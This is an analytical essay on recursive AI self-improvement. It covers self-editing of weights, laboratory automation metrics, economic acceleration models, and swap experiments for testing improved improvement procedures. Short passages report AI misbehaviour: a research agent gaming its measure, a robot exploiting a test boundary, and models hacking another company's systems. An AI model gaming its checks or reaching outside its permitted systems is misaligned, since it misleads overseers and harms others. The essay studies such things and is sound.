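The model's evidence about itself also came from outside. People supplied the practice problems and reference answers, and the researchers' program did the grading. Although the model chose what to change in itself, these outside sources determined what counted as better. A similar session on the quality of its essays, for example, would have required another evaluator.

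#### What the smaller models did

The researchers gave the same task to three smaller models from the same family. The one with 2 billion weights wrote code that failed nine times out of ten, said that it was a text model without weights, and made no edit. The one with 4 billion weights added random noise to its weights. In each of its 17 paired tests, the original weights solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited weights solved none. It still kept adding edits until the end, when it withdrew them all.

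The model with 9 billion weights tested its edits only on problems it already failed, so the tests could not show any drop in accuracy. It submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy on held-out problems from 47.5% to 0%.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to rewrite oneself emerges with scale. The smaller models do seem to have failed at experimental method, which larger models tend to handle better. But the evidence is thin, because the paper analyses only one self-editing session for each smaller size. The largest model had many more attempts, and it succeeded in sessions with shorter answers, where each test used fewer tokens. In its one complete session under the same token limit as the smaller models, it also withdrew its edit.

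#### Repairing a damaged copy

A failed session could mean that the model is a poor editor or that no good edit exists. To distinguish these cases, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model in a known place, overwriting eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with strong random noise. The damaged copy solved none of 200 held-out problems. They then asked the undamaged model to repair the copy, telling it only that some values were corrupted.

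The model compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 in the others. The model capped the extreme values in the damaged matrix and, unnecessarily, in 19 others. The copy then solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised the copy's score to 55.0%. The repair also raised accuracy on questions about images from 7.3% to 70.2%, although the model had tested it only on mathematics.

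The smaller models could not repair their own damaged copies at all, even though this kind of damage shows up clearly in a simple statistic. A weakness that comes from training usually can't be traced to a single matrix. The undamaged model also did the diagnosis, and a model with a real fault could not rely on having an undamaged version to diagnose it.

*Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the Rio Times' automated newsroom, found no independent replication of the study by 26 November 2026. Fan and colleagues did not compare the self-edits with a short run of gradient training aimed at the same failure. Syed's results suggest that such training could be hard to outperform.

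### Whether the wall is only a limit of tools

Fan and colleagues call the separation between training and ordinary use "a limit of our tools, not a property of intelligence". It is hard to dispute that intelligence doesn't require this separation, because people learn while they work, and so does AERA. For large language models, though, the separation is only partly a limit of our tools.

Self-editing removes one obstacle, the extra memory that training needs. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes per weight to hold the weights, the gradients and the training program's records. For a model with 27 billion weights, that is about 430 gigabytes, compared with 54 for running it. A self-editing session needs only the equipment that runs the model, and the sessions that produced the largest gains took a few hours on a single graphics processor. But adapters had already greatly reduced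 the memory needed for training, so memory was not the main reason training and use were kept separate.

Forgetting is a harder obstacle, and the experiment provides little evidence about it. Fan and colleagues tested the self-edits only on mathematics, so the edits may have weakened other abilities. Syed checked for this in his own edits. After the one with 139,750 weights, the small model's score on a programming test with long reasoning switched off fell from 34.1% to 29.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Single edits from the original weights also can't show what would happen after hundreds of edits in a row, when SEAL's forgetting and the loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues found would matter most.

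Self-editing sessions also separate learning from use. The model stops answering users' questions, studies practice problems, proposes a change and tests it. If the change passes, the new version goes into use, and its weights stay fixed until the next session. Developers already follow this cycle, but here it takes hours instead of months and the model proposes the change. This might be enough for a seed AI, which needs to keep its gains but does not need to make them during a conversation.

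Better tools would not remove the need for testing. The Rio Times points out that a model that has edited itself is no longer the version that passed review. Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every self-made model before use, after its safety and skill have been evaluated, though their experiments measured only accuracy and whether the model finished its answers. A developer could perhaps test one shared model that changed every week, but if a million users each had a model that changed overnight, there would be a million new versions to test every morning. The developer could test the editing method instead, or allow changes to only a few weights, but would then know less about any one version than developers know about a frozen model today.

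## Whether a laboratory and its models form one self-improving system

Developers learn from one frozen model before they train the next, and models now do much of the work in between. If "the system" means the whole laboratory, including its staff, code, computers and models, then freezing a model's weights doesn't stop the system from learning, and the frozen model helps to build the next one.

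### How a frozen model contributes to its successor

Suppose engineers ask a frozen model to speed up the program that trains new models. The model finds that the processors wait for data during a fifth of every training step. It rewrites the code that delivers the data and runs the tests, and an engineer approves the change. The next training run processes 25% more text in the same time and produces a slightly better model. The engineers then ask that model to look for further speedups.

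Public use of model N also helps the laboratory build model N+1. The tasks model N fails at can become training tasks, and the money customers pay buys chips.

Neither half of the incompatibility argument applies to a laboratory like this, because it revises its training objectives between versions and keeps what it learns in its code, its data and the next model's weights. It also meets the four conditions for recursion, as long as it judges its changes well enough for its models to keep improving.

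*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models recursive self-improvement in a whole research and development system rather than a single agent. In its equations, the strength of the loop depends on how much a more capable AI raises the productivity of later research, and on how fast improvement gets harder as capability rises. Gains also take time to produce better research. In the example above, the faster code adds nothing to the engineers' abilities until the next run has finished and the new model has passed its tests. Some of the potential gain may also be lost, for instance if the laboratory has no good text left for the faster program to read.

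### Drexler's alternative to a self-rewriting agent

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pointed out that AI improves through research and development, which consists of many separate tasks, such as preparing data, designing networks, running experiments and comparing results. Developers can automate these one at a time. The more they automate, the faster the process goes. If they automated every task, AI technology would be improving AI technology without any system having rewritten itself.

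Drexler also objected to treating learning and competence as one thing. A system can be very good at a task without being the system that learned how to do it. He describes general intelligence as belonging to a large collection of AI services, including one that develops new services. Suppose a hospital wants software that reads a new kind of scan. One service gathers examples, another designs and trains a network, and a third tests it. The hospital gets a frozen product that will never learn anything else, but the collection of services has acquired a new skill.

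On Drexler's account, current practice is a natural way to get recursive improvement because it already keeps the learning process separate from the product that performs tasks. He thought this approach would also be easier to control than a self-rewriting agent, since people could inspect the intermediate products and decide which services to build.

Drexler was less successful in predicting what the parts would look like. He emphasised specialised services, whereas laboratories now give very different tasks to copies of the same general models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. But improvement still happens where Drexler expected it to, in the process that produces the models.

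Such a laboratory fits Good's description better than Yudkowsky's definition of 1999.

### What people still contribute

The obvious objection to treating a laboratory and its models as one self-improving system is that people choose the directions and objectives. A laboratory in 2015 also changed its methods, kept the changes and used them in the next project, but nobody would have called it a seed AI. Counting the staff as part of the system doesn't answer this objection, because every firm with a research department would then improve itself without outside help. The test for a seed AI is how much of the improvement would continue if the people stopped contributing.

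Chen and colleagues classify self-improving systems by who validates the improvements. In the first group, a person may review each change. In the second, the process scores itself and a person only audits the outcomes. In the third, no person takes part. Nearly all the research they surveyed belongs to the second group. They also divide the problem of choosing research directions into checking whether a direction succeeded and deciding what is worth evaluating. Better evaluators would make the first part easier, but they don't help with the second.

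Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives some evidence about the research judgement of its models. The company's researchers searched real sessions for moments when a colleague had taken an unproductive detour. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the colleague had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the 129 comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

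These were moments when the colleague had chosen badly. At another 127 moments, when the colleague had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If a researcher faced equal numbers of each kind, the model would do better than the researcher about 42% of the time. That makes the model useful as a second opinion, but it doesn't justify letting the model take over.

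Anthropic replies that the choice of research direction may matter less than people think. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It adds that even if Claude never develops good research taste, each researcher can direct far more work than before.

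This is a reasonable argument for faster progress, but not for progress that no longer needs people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects that the argument treats as one. Better AI technology produces more research per unit of computing power, and it also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The paper's model treats research tasks as complements, meaning that extra work on one task does little to make up for too little work on another. As long as some tasks still need people, adding AI labour therefore helps less and less, so shrinking the share of those tasks is essential.

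People can also stop the loop. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### Whether this is only ordinary progress

Blacksmiths used their hammers to make better hammers, and chip designers use computers to design the next generation of chips. A sceptic could say that laboratories using models to build better models are doing the same thing, and that "self-improvement" is just a more exciting name for it.

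Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, concede that almost any technology would count as recursively self-improving under some definitions. They therefore ask, more narrowly, whether AI capabilities would keep accelerating if no input from outside the loop grew, including the number of human researchers and the computing power for training. They call this **self-sustaining acceleration**. Older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, fall far short of this because each advance made the next one harder, and steady growth required more and more research.

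AI could differ from tools such as hammers because it can supply the research labour itself. A more efficient model can run as more copies on the same chips, and each copy can do research. Whether that makes the feedback strong enough is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from the laboratories' own figures.

### Counting the work that models do

Anthropic's report of June 2026 contains several such figures. "Merged" code is code that the company has accepted into its main codebase.

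| Measure | Result | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Who decided what to write, and how much it mattered |
| Merged lines of code per engineer per day | 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Quality; Anthropic calls it almost certainly an overstatement of productivity |
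| Research staff's estimates of their own output, compared with using no AI | Median of 4 times as much in a March 2026 poll of 130 people | Errors in self-assessment |
| Speed-up of a program that trains a small model | About 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Everything except optimisation towards a given score |

The last measure is the best controlled, because every model gets the same task and a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The absolute size of a speed-up means little, since it depends on how slow the original program was.

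Self-assessment is the weakest of the four. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which the company had used in a risk report that February. METR found that the results provided little evidence about risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. METR's own research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

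In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, a prototype R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint reported that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction. None was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records.

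The index measures the share of work that AI leads, which can be quite different from AI's share of the progress. If the 26% had taken no time and everything else had stayed the same, the laboratory would have worked only 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The share can also rise without AI replacing any human work. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce a class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic lists this among the work that wouldn't have happened without AI. Such work raises AI's share but may not bring the next model any closer.

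### Longer and more open-ended tasks

In another experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

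Benchmarks of AI research give mixed results. Citing recent system cards, Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems. They also cite *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), in which Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in both research taste and execution.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction, and said that people still set its research priorities.

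METR's **time horizon** results also fit the comparison to an intern. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For Mythos Preview, METR could only say that it was at least 16 hours, because the model had reached the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure. The measure therefore can't show whether a model can manage a project of several weeks, which a laboratory would want to know. A model with a 12-hour horizon also fails half the time on tasks of that length, and someone has to notice the failures.

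### Why faster work need not mean faster progress

When one part of a process speeds up, the parts that don't speed up set the pace. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does 90% of the work four times as fast and the rest stays as it was, the whole goes

1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / 4) ≈ 3.1

times as fast. However quick the AI becomes, it can never go more than ten times as fast unless the remaining tenth shrinks. Anthropic has already found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code, and that its staff now have more ideas than they can pursue.

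So the eightfold increase in code merged by Anthropic's engineers is consistent with the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, which reports no sustained twofold acceleration. The second finding matters more for a seed AI because it concerns the pace of improvement. The test is fairly blunt, though, since a laboratory whose progress had sped up by half would also show no twofold acceleration. METR similarly criticised the February risk report for an argument that left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

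Outsiders can check very little of this. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders see only what laboratories choose to publish, and that the most advanced work is the least visible. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'.

### When the feedback sustains itself

Suppose AI does all the research at a laboratory that buys no more chips and improves only its software. Software efficiency is how much capability the laboratory gets from a given amount of computing power, so doubling it lets the laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

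Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of **cumulative research effort**, meaning all the research done so far. If ideas get harder to find quickly, *r* is small. For efficiency to double once, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes that many times as much new research as the one before. But the laboratory now has twice as many researchers. The time for one doubling, divided by the time for the previous one, is therefore

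2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

At *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, so twice as many researchers need twice as long to do it. At *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes about 1.59 times as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers finish it in 0.79 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Time for each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes |
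| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 256 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | about 3 weeks |

The threshold at 1 is the same kind as the one for the compiler that compiles itself. Below it, progress slows even in a laboratory with no human researchers, so full automation is not enough for an intelligence explosion.

A value above 1 also may not last. At *r* = 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 29 months, which is impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways it could fall early, leaving only a "growth spurt". First, some parts of the software have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can be made at most twice as fast. Second, progress can be uneven. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts the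 amount needed for one by a factor of 100 but can't improve the other. Training then needs 50.5% of the original computing power, and further improvements to the first process save almost nothing.

### How strong the feedback is now

Laboratories still employ people, so an estimate for the present has to include how much better models actually help with research. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three numbers:

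return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the counterpart of *r*. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research inputs gives an estimate of it. One study found that efficiency roughly tripled each year, as did the number of staff and the computing power for experiments, so the return is about 1. On that estimate, a fully automated laboratory would be at the threshold.

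They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks and is produced by Epoch AI. The third number is about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If the return is 1, research effort must also double for the next doubling of efficiency to come as quickly. That works out to roughly 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to keep up that pace, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

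Nobody has directly measured how much a laboratory's research effort rises as its models improve. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview and assumed that AI had given no clear benefit in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by a little under half. Research effort would need to double for the loop to sustain an acceleration by itself, so the loop adds to progress but is too weak to do that.

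They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and it covers only the work of people, who are one input to research among several. Both points suggest that 9% is too high. But 9% is an average over more than a year, during which the models changed a great deal. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI had raised output to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten points and to four times that level over the last six. The recent gain would then be about 18% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

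The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly growth in software efficiency that range from 1.5 times, for pretraining small models, to 10 times, for all stages of development combined, with 2.5 times for pretraining at the largest scale. If research inputs tripled each year, the required gain per point would be about 18% with growth of 2.5 times and about 7% with growth of 10 times, so in the second case the present 9% would already be enough. An economist might accept the published conclusion that feedback is too weak as the most reasonable reading of poor data, but give it little weight because changing one disputed input can reverse it.

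Even a real acceleration might be narrow. Training programs, mathematics and much of coding are easy to score, so a laboratory could make faster and faster progress on these while its models made only ordinary progress elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a general one.

### Whether computing power limits the loop

AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. If a laboratory had a hundred times as many of these researchers but no more computing power for experiments, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

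How much this matters depends on the **elasticity of substitution**, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, for example by designing them more carefully. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. The table shows how a laboratory's research output changes as it adds researchers but no computing power. It uses a standard formula that gives both inputs equal weight, and the values of σ are illustrative.

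| Researchers | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| No limit | No limit | 2 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this implies for a laboratory with fully automated research and a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, an explosion happens when *r* is above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and an explosion is possible only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would have caused one anyway. They consider that fairly implausible.

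They then tried to estimate σ from the behavior of four companies between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If computing and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have used much more computing power per employee. If they are complements, the ratio should have changed little.

Two measures of research computing gave opposite results. With computing measured in raw calculations, the estimate of σ was 2.58, which means researchers and computing power replace each other easily. The other measure was the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. This number grows much more slowly because the models grow too, and each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate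 is statistically indistinguishable from 0, at which extra researchers without extra experiments achieve nothing.

Both estimates are weakly supported. They rest on only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the second estimate because, as they acknowledge, it makes the number of large experiments constant. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took up about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. The error would matter little if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but it could invalidate both results if the true ratio changed over time.

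The disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace full-scale ones. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of the size, a laboratory can run a thousand experiments with the computing power needed for one at full scale. More efficient software doesn't help in the same way, because it reduces the computing power needed for small experiments and full-sized models by the same proportion. Whitfill and Wu treat skill at extrapolating from small models as fixed. If AI researchers kept getting better at this, the shortage of computing power would matter less than the second estimate suggests.

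Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that past improvements in algorithms helped large models more than small ones. A laboratory that stopped buying chips might therefore discover excellent methods but lack the computing power to benefit from them. But researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because their companies kept building larger models, and they might have found others if computing power had stopped growing.

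Laboratories keep buying chips, and better models help to pay for them. If computing power turns out to be the limit, the loop will still run, but only as fast as a company can raise money, find electricity and build data centres.

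## Testing whether a system has become better at improving itself

A single program is easier to study than a laboratory, where the staff, computing power and models all change at the same time and it is hard to say how much each adds to progress. Researchers can copy the program, go back to an earlier version, and replace one part while the rest stays the same. They can then test whether the program has become better at improving itself, although few have done the experiment.

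### Three kinds of progress

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu et al., 2026) distinguishes between getting better at tasks, keeping existing abilities, and improving the procedure that makes the changes. For example, an agent that repairs faulty programs might repair more of them after rewriting its own harness, and it might keep or lose abilities it had before. It might also become better at rewriting itself, so that its next changes help more than an earlier version's would have.

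A held-out test of the first and last versions is enough to measure the gain on tasks. To measure retention, researchers need to repeat older tests after every round and report each result separately, because an average can hide losses. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a system, ECG-RSI, whose error rate on its own feedback data fell from about 40% to 21% over three rounds. On seven outside benchmarks, the successive gains were 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points, and three scores fell in the last round.

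### Why rising scores cannot separate them

How much an agent gains from a round of self-improvement depends on how many easy fixes remain, as well as on how good its improvement procedure is. Suppose an agent's first round takes its score from 40 to 46 and its sixth takes it from 58 to 64. If the easy gains had gone by the sixth round, the procedure has probably improved, even though both rounds added six points. An agent that has just learned to run tests, on the other hand, may have dozens of easy fixes within reach, and its gains would then grow even if its procedure stayed the same.

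The scores from the run can't show whether the system has become better at improving itself, because the run applied the original procedure only to the original agent and the fifth-generation procedure only to the fifth-generation agent. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that if each state of a system always comes with the same improvement procedure, no amount of data from ordinary runs can separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the state.

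Comparing rounds that started from the same score doesn't show whether a system has become better at improving itself either. In their example, systems A and B both score 0, and any improvement procedure raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. Someone who saw an early procedure work on A and a later one work on B would wrongly conclude that the later procedure was much better.

The number of changes a system accepts is even weaker evidence. Suppose a system tries 99 changes, none of which makes it any better or worse, and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. If the errors in the scores are independent, the chance that the second score sets a record is 1/2, the chance for the third is 1/3, and so on. Counting the original system's score as the first, the expected number of accepted changes is

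1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

With 1,000 useless changes it is 6.5. A system can therefore produce a respectable list of "improvements" by chance alone.

### The swap experiment

To separate the procedure from the system it works on, researchers have to combine them in ways that did not occur in the original run. The simplest way is a **swap experiment**:

1. Save the original improvement procedure and the fifth-generation one, and stop both from changing further.
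2. Give each an identical copy of the same starting system, which scores 40.
3. Let each work on its copy with the same budget.
4. Test the two resulting systems on the same held-out tasks.

Each procedure is judged by its gain over the starting score, as with imp@*k*, the measure for hyperagents. If the original procedure lifts the score from 40 to 46 and the fifth lifts it from 40 to 52, the gains are 6 and 12, so the ability to improve has doubled on this measure. If both reach 46, the fifth procedure is no better than the original, and whatever the agent gained in five rounds was task performance.

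The qualifier "on this measure" matters because the result can depend on the starting system. The table continues the invented example, in which researchers ran both procedures on two starting systems.

| Starting system | Score after the original procedure | Score after the fifth procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original agent, scoring 40 | 46 | 52 |
| Fifth-generation agent, scoring 58 | 60 | 64 |

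The original run produced only the scores of 46 and 64, each a gain of six points. The swap produced the scores of 52 and 60, which show that the fifth procedure is two to three times as effective as the original.

In some agents, the same code does the tasks and makes the changes. Researchers can still run the experiment by having the original agent and the fifth-generation agent each edit a separate copy of the original agent's code.

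Researchers can usually tell from a system's code and logs whether it meets three of the four conditions for recursion, namely that it can change its improvement procedure, keeps the changes and uses the changed procedure next time. The swap experiment tests the fourth condition, that the system judges changes well enough to gain overall, for changes to the procedure itself.

### Controls

**Computing power** has to be equal, or the fifth procedure could win simply by trying more candidates. Giving both the same number of attempts isn't enough, because one may use far more tokens per attempt. It also helps to compare them with a simple use of the same computing power, such as many independent attempts at each task. *Dalek* (2026) cites research in which automatic changes to a harness did not consistently beat such simple uses of extra computing power.

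Pu and colleagues recommend accounting separately for the cost of developing the fifth procedure. For example, if five rounds of development cost $50,000 and the new procedure saves $500 per use, it pays for itself only after 100 uses.

Each procedure must be run several times because its final score can vary considerably from run to run. Suppose these scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. With three runs per procedure, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 5 × √(2/3), or about 4.1 points, so a six-point lead could easily be luck. With 12 runs per procedure, the standard error is about 2.0 points, and a six-point lead is hard to attribute to chance.

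The fifth procedure may also carry over useful material from its earlier work, such as notes that contain parts of solutions. Testing it on new tasks and new starting systems shows whether it has learned to improve things in general. Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not count one comparison as a proper swap because the later procedure had brought pieces of solutions with it.

A single swap can show that the procedure improved once, but not whether it keeps improving. Several rounds of swaps might show that the original, fifth and tenth procedures produce gains of 6, 12 and 12 points, which would mean that the system had stopped getting better at improving itself. Gains of 6, 12 and 20 would suggest that its progress was speeding up.

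*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper on robots, proposes a stricter test. The updated procedure revises itself twice, once with everything it has learned and once with only its earlier knowledge. The better-informed revision has to beat both the other revision and the updated procedure itself. This also tests whether the system can use its changed procedure to make a further change.

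Finally, the system must have no influence on **the evaluator** that scores the result. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robot that kept only changes that passed several tests. In 123 rounds it never completed the task it was supposed to learn. The test for reaching an object used a spherical boundary around the object, and the robot had learned to stop exactly on that boundary.

Even a separate evaluator can mislead if it shares the mistakes of the one that guided the search. The audited gain is then wrong by

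λ × (increase in the first evaluator's bias),

where λ is the extent to which the second evaluator shares that bias. For instance, if the system's answers have become more persuasive without becoming more correct, and this adds 10 points to the first evaluator's scores, an evaluator with λ = 0.5 will overstate the gain by 5 points.

A revised improvement procedure can outperform the original and still do harm, as when the original makes a system four points worse and the fifth version makes it one point worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) therefore requires the revised procedure to produce a positive gain as well as outperform the earlier one.

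### What researchers have tested so far

Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies whose authors describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 26 of them, the authors claimed that the improvement procedure had become better. The table shows which comparison, if any, they made to support this claim.

| Comparison | Studies |
| --- | --- |
| Earlier and later procedures, same starting system, equal budgets | 4 |
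| The same, but without stating that budgets were equal | 3 |
| A whole run with a changing procedure and one with a fixed procedure | 7 |
| Some other comparison | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The ablations of the Darwin Gödel Machine compared whole runs in which the self-improvement procedure could change with runs in which it was fixed. This kind of comparison shows whether letting the procedure change helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the later procedure, because the two runs soon produce different agents.

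The counts cover only studies that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or something close to it. An AI assistant did the first round of coding, and it was fairly unreliable. A third reader settled 177 disagreements between the assistant and a human coder, and found the human right in 174. The table is more trustworthy because an independent coder checked every comparison in it.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not count the main transfer test in Zhang and colleagues' Hyperagents as a swap, because the task agent was moved along with the meta agent. Hyperagents also reports results for the meta agent alone.

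The clearest of the four proper swaps is in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which made two copies of one released system and improved one with the original procedure and the other with an updated procedure. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that the original procedure added 4.9 points and the updated one 7.2, so the ability to improve had grown by nearly half on this measure. The Self-Taught Optimizer's self-improved procedure beat the original when the underlying model was GPT-4, but not when it was GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, which fits the idea that a frozen model limits what a better harness can do.

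### The ignition test

A swap can also be inconclusive. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², a system that rewrites the harness of an AI research agent. An inner agent works on tasks such as training a model or designing an algorithm, with a fixed dollar budget for each task. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code, and the system keeps a rewrite if it does better on data that the inner agent can't see.

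In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the inner agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. In two more runs, it accepted two and four rewrites. These counts are close to the roughly four expected by chance, so they are poor evidence of improvement.

The results on the four outside benchmarks are much better evidence. The final agent matched or beat the company's own agent, which took two years of human work, on all of them. One benchmark was on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the tasks used for selection. In a separate test on code for graphics processors, the final agent gamed its measure in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for the first agent.

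All of this concerns how well the inner agent does research. The outer agent made the changes, and it was the company's human-built agent for all eight days. The improved agents therefore never made the next improvement, so the main run did not meet the condition that a system uses its changed procedure.

Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an **ignition test**. They took the agent that was best after 50 steps and used it as the outer agent in three new runs of 50 steps each. In three other runs, they used the human-built agent as the outer agent. All six runs started from the same inner agent.

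The average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The discovered agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the human-built agent took about 40, so the discovered agent may work faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and they say that doing enough runs to settle the question would be prohibitively expensive.

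The design also makes the test rather hard to pass. The discovered agent had to compete with an experienced team's product rather than with the simple agent it descended from. The starting agent was also already good, and both averages ended close to the best grade of the first run, so there may have been little left to gain. Starting the swap from the first agent, at 0.703, would have given a better procedure more room to raise the grade.

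### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The swap experiment measures a procedure after the fact, but a system that is still searching needs an estimate that takes less compute to decide which of its agents are worth developing. Zhang and colleagues used coding scores for this in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) argued in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that such scores can mislead, and instead scored agents by how well their descendants performed.

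They named their system after the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word **clade** for a common ancestor together with all its descendants. The quantity they would like to know is an agent's clade-metaproductivity:

CMP(a) = E[highest U(a′) among a and its descendants when the search ends],

where U is an agent's true performance on the tasks and E means the expected value. An agent can therefore score well by having one excellent descendant, however poor it is itself.

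Nobody can know this value during the search, so the system estimates it from the tests taken so far:

estimate = tests passed by a and its descendants / tests taken by a and its descendants.

Suppose agent A passes 5 of 10 tests, and its two descendants pass 4 and 3 of 10. Agent B passes 4 of 10, and its two descendants pass 6 and 8. Pooling each agent's results with its descendants' gives 12 of 30, or 40%, for A and 18 of 30, or 60%, for B. A search guided by the agents' own scores would develop A further, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the pooled estimates and would usually develop B. It chooses partly at random so that lines with few tests are sometimes developed too.

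Wenyi Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true CMP could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that proofs use no resources and that only the final agent matters. The practical system can only estimate CMP, so the Gödel machine's guarantee does not apply to it.

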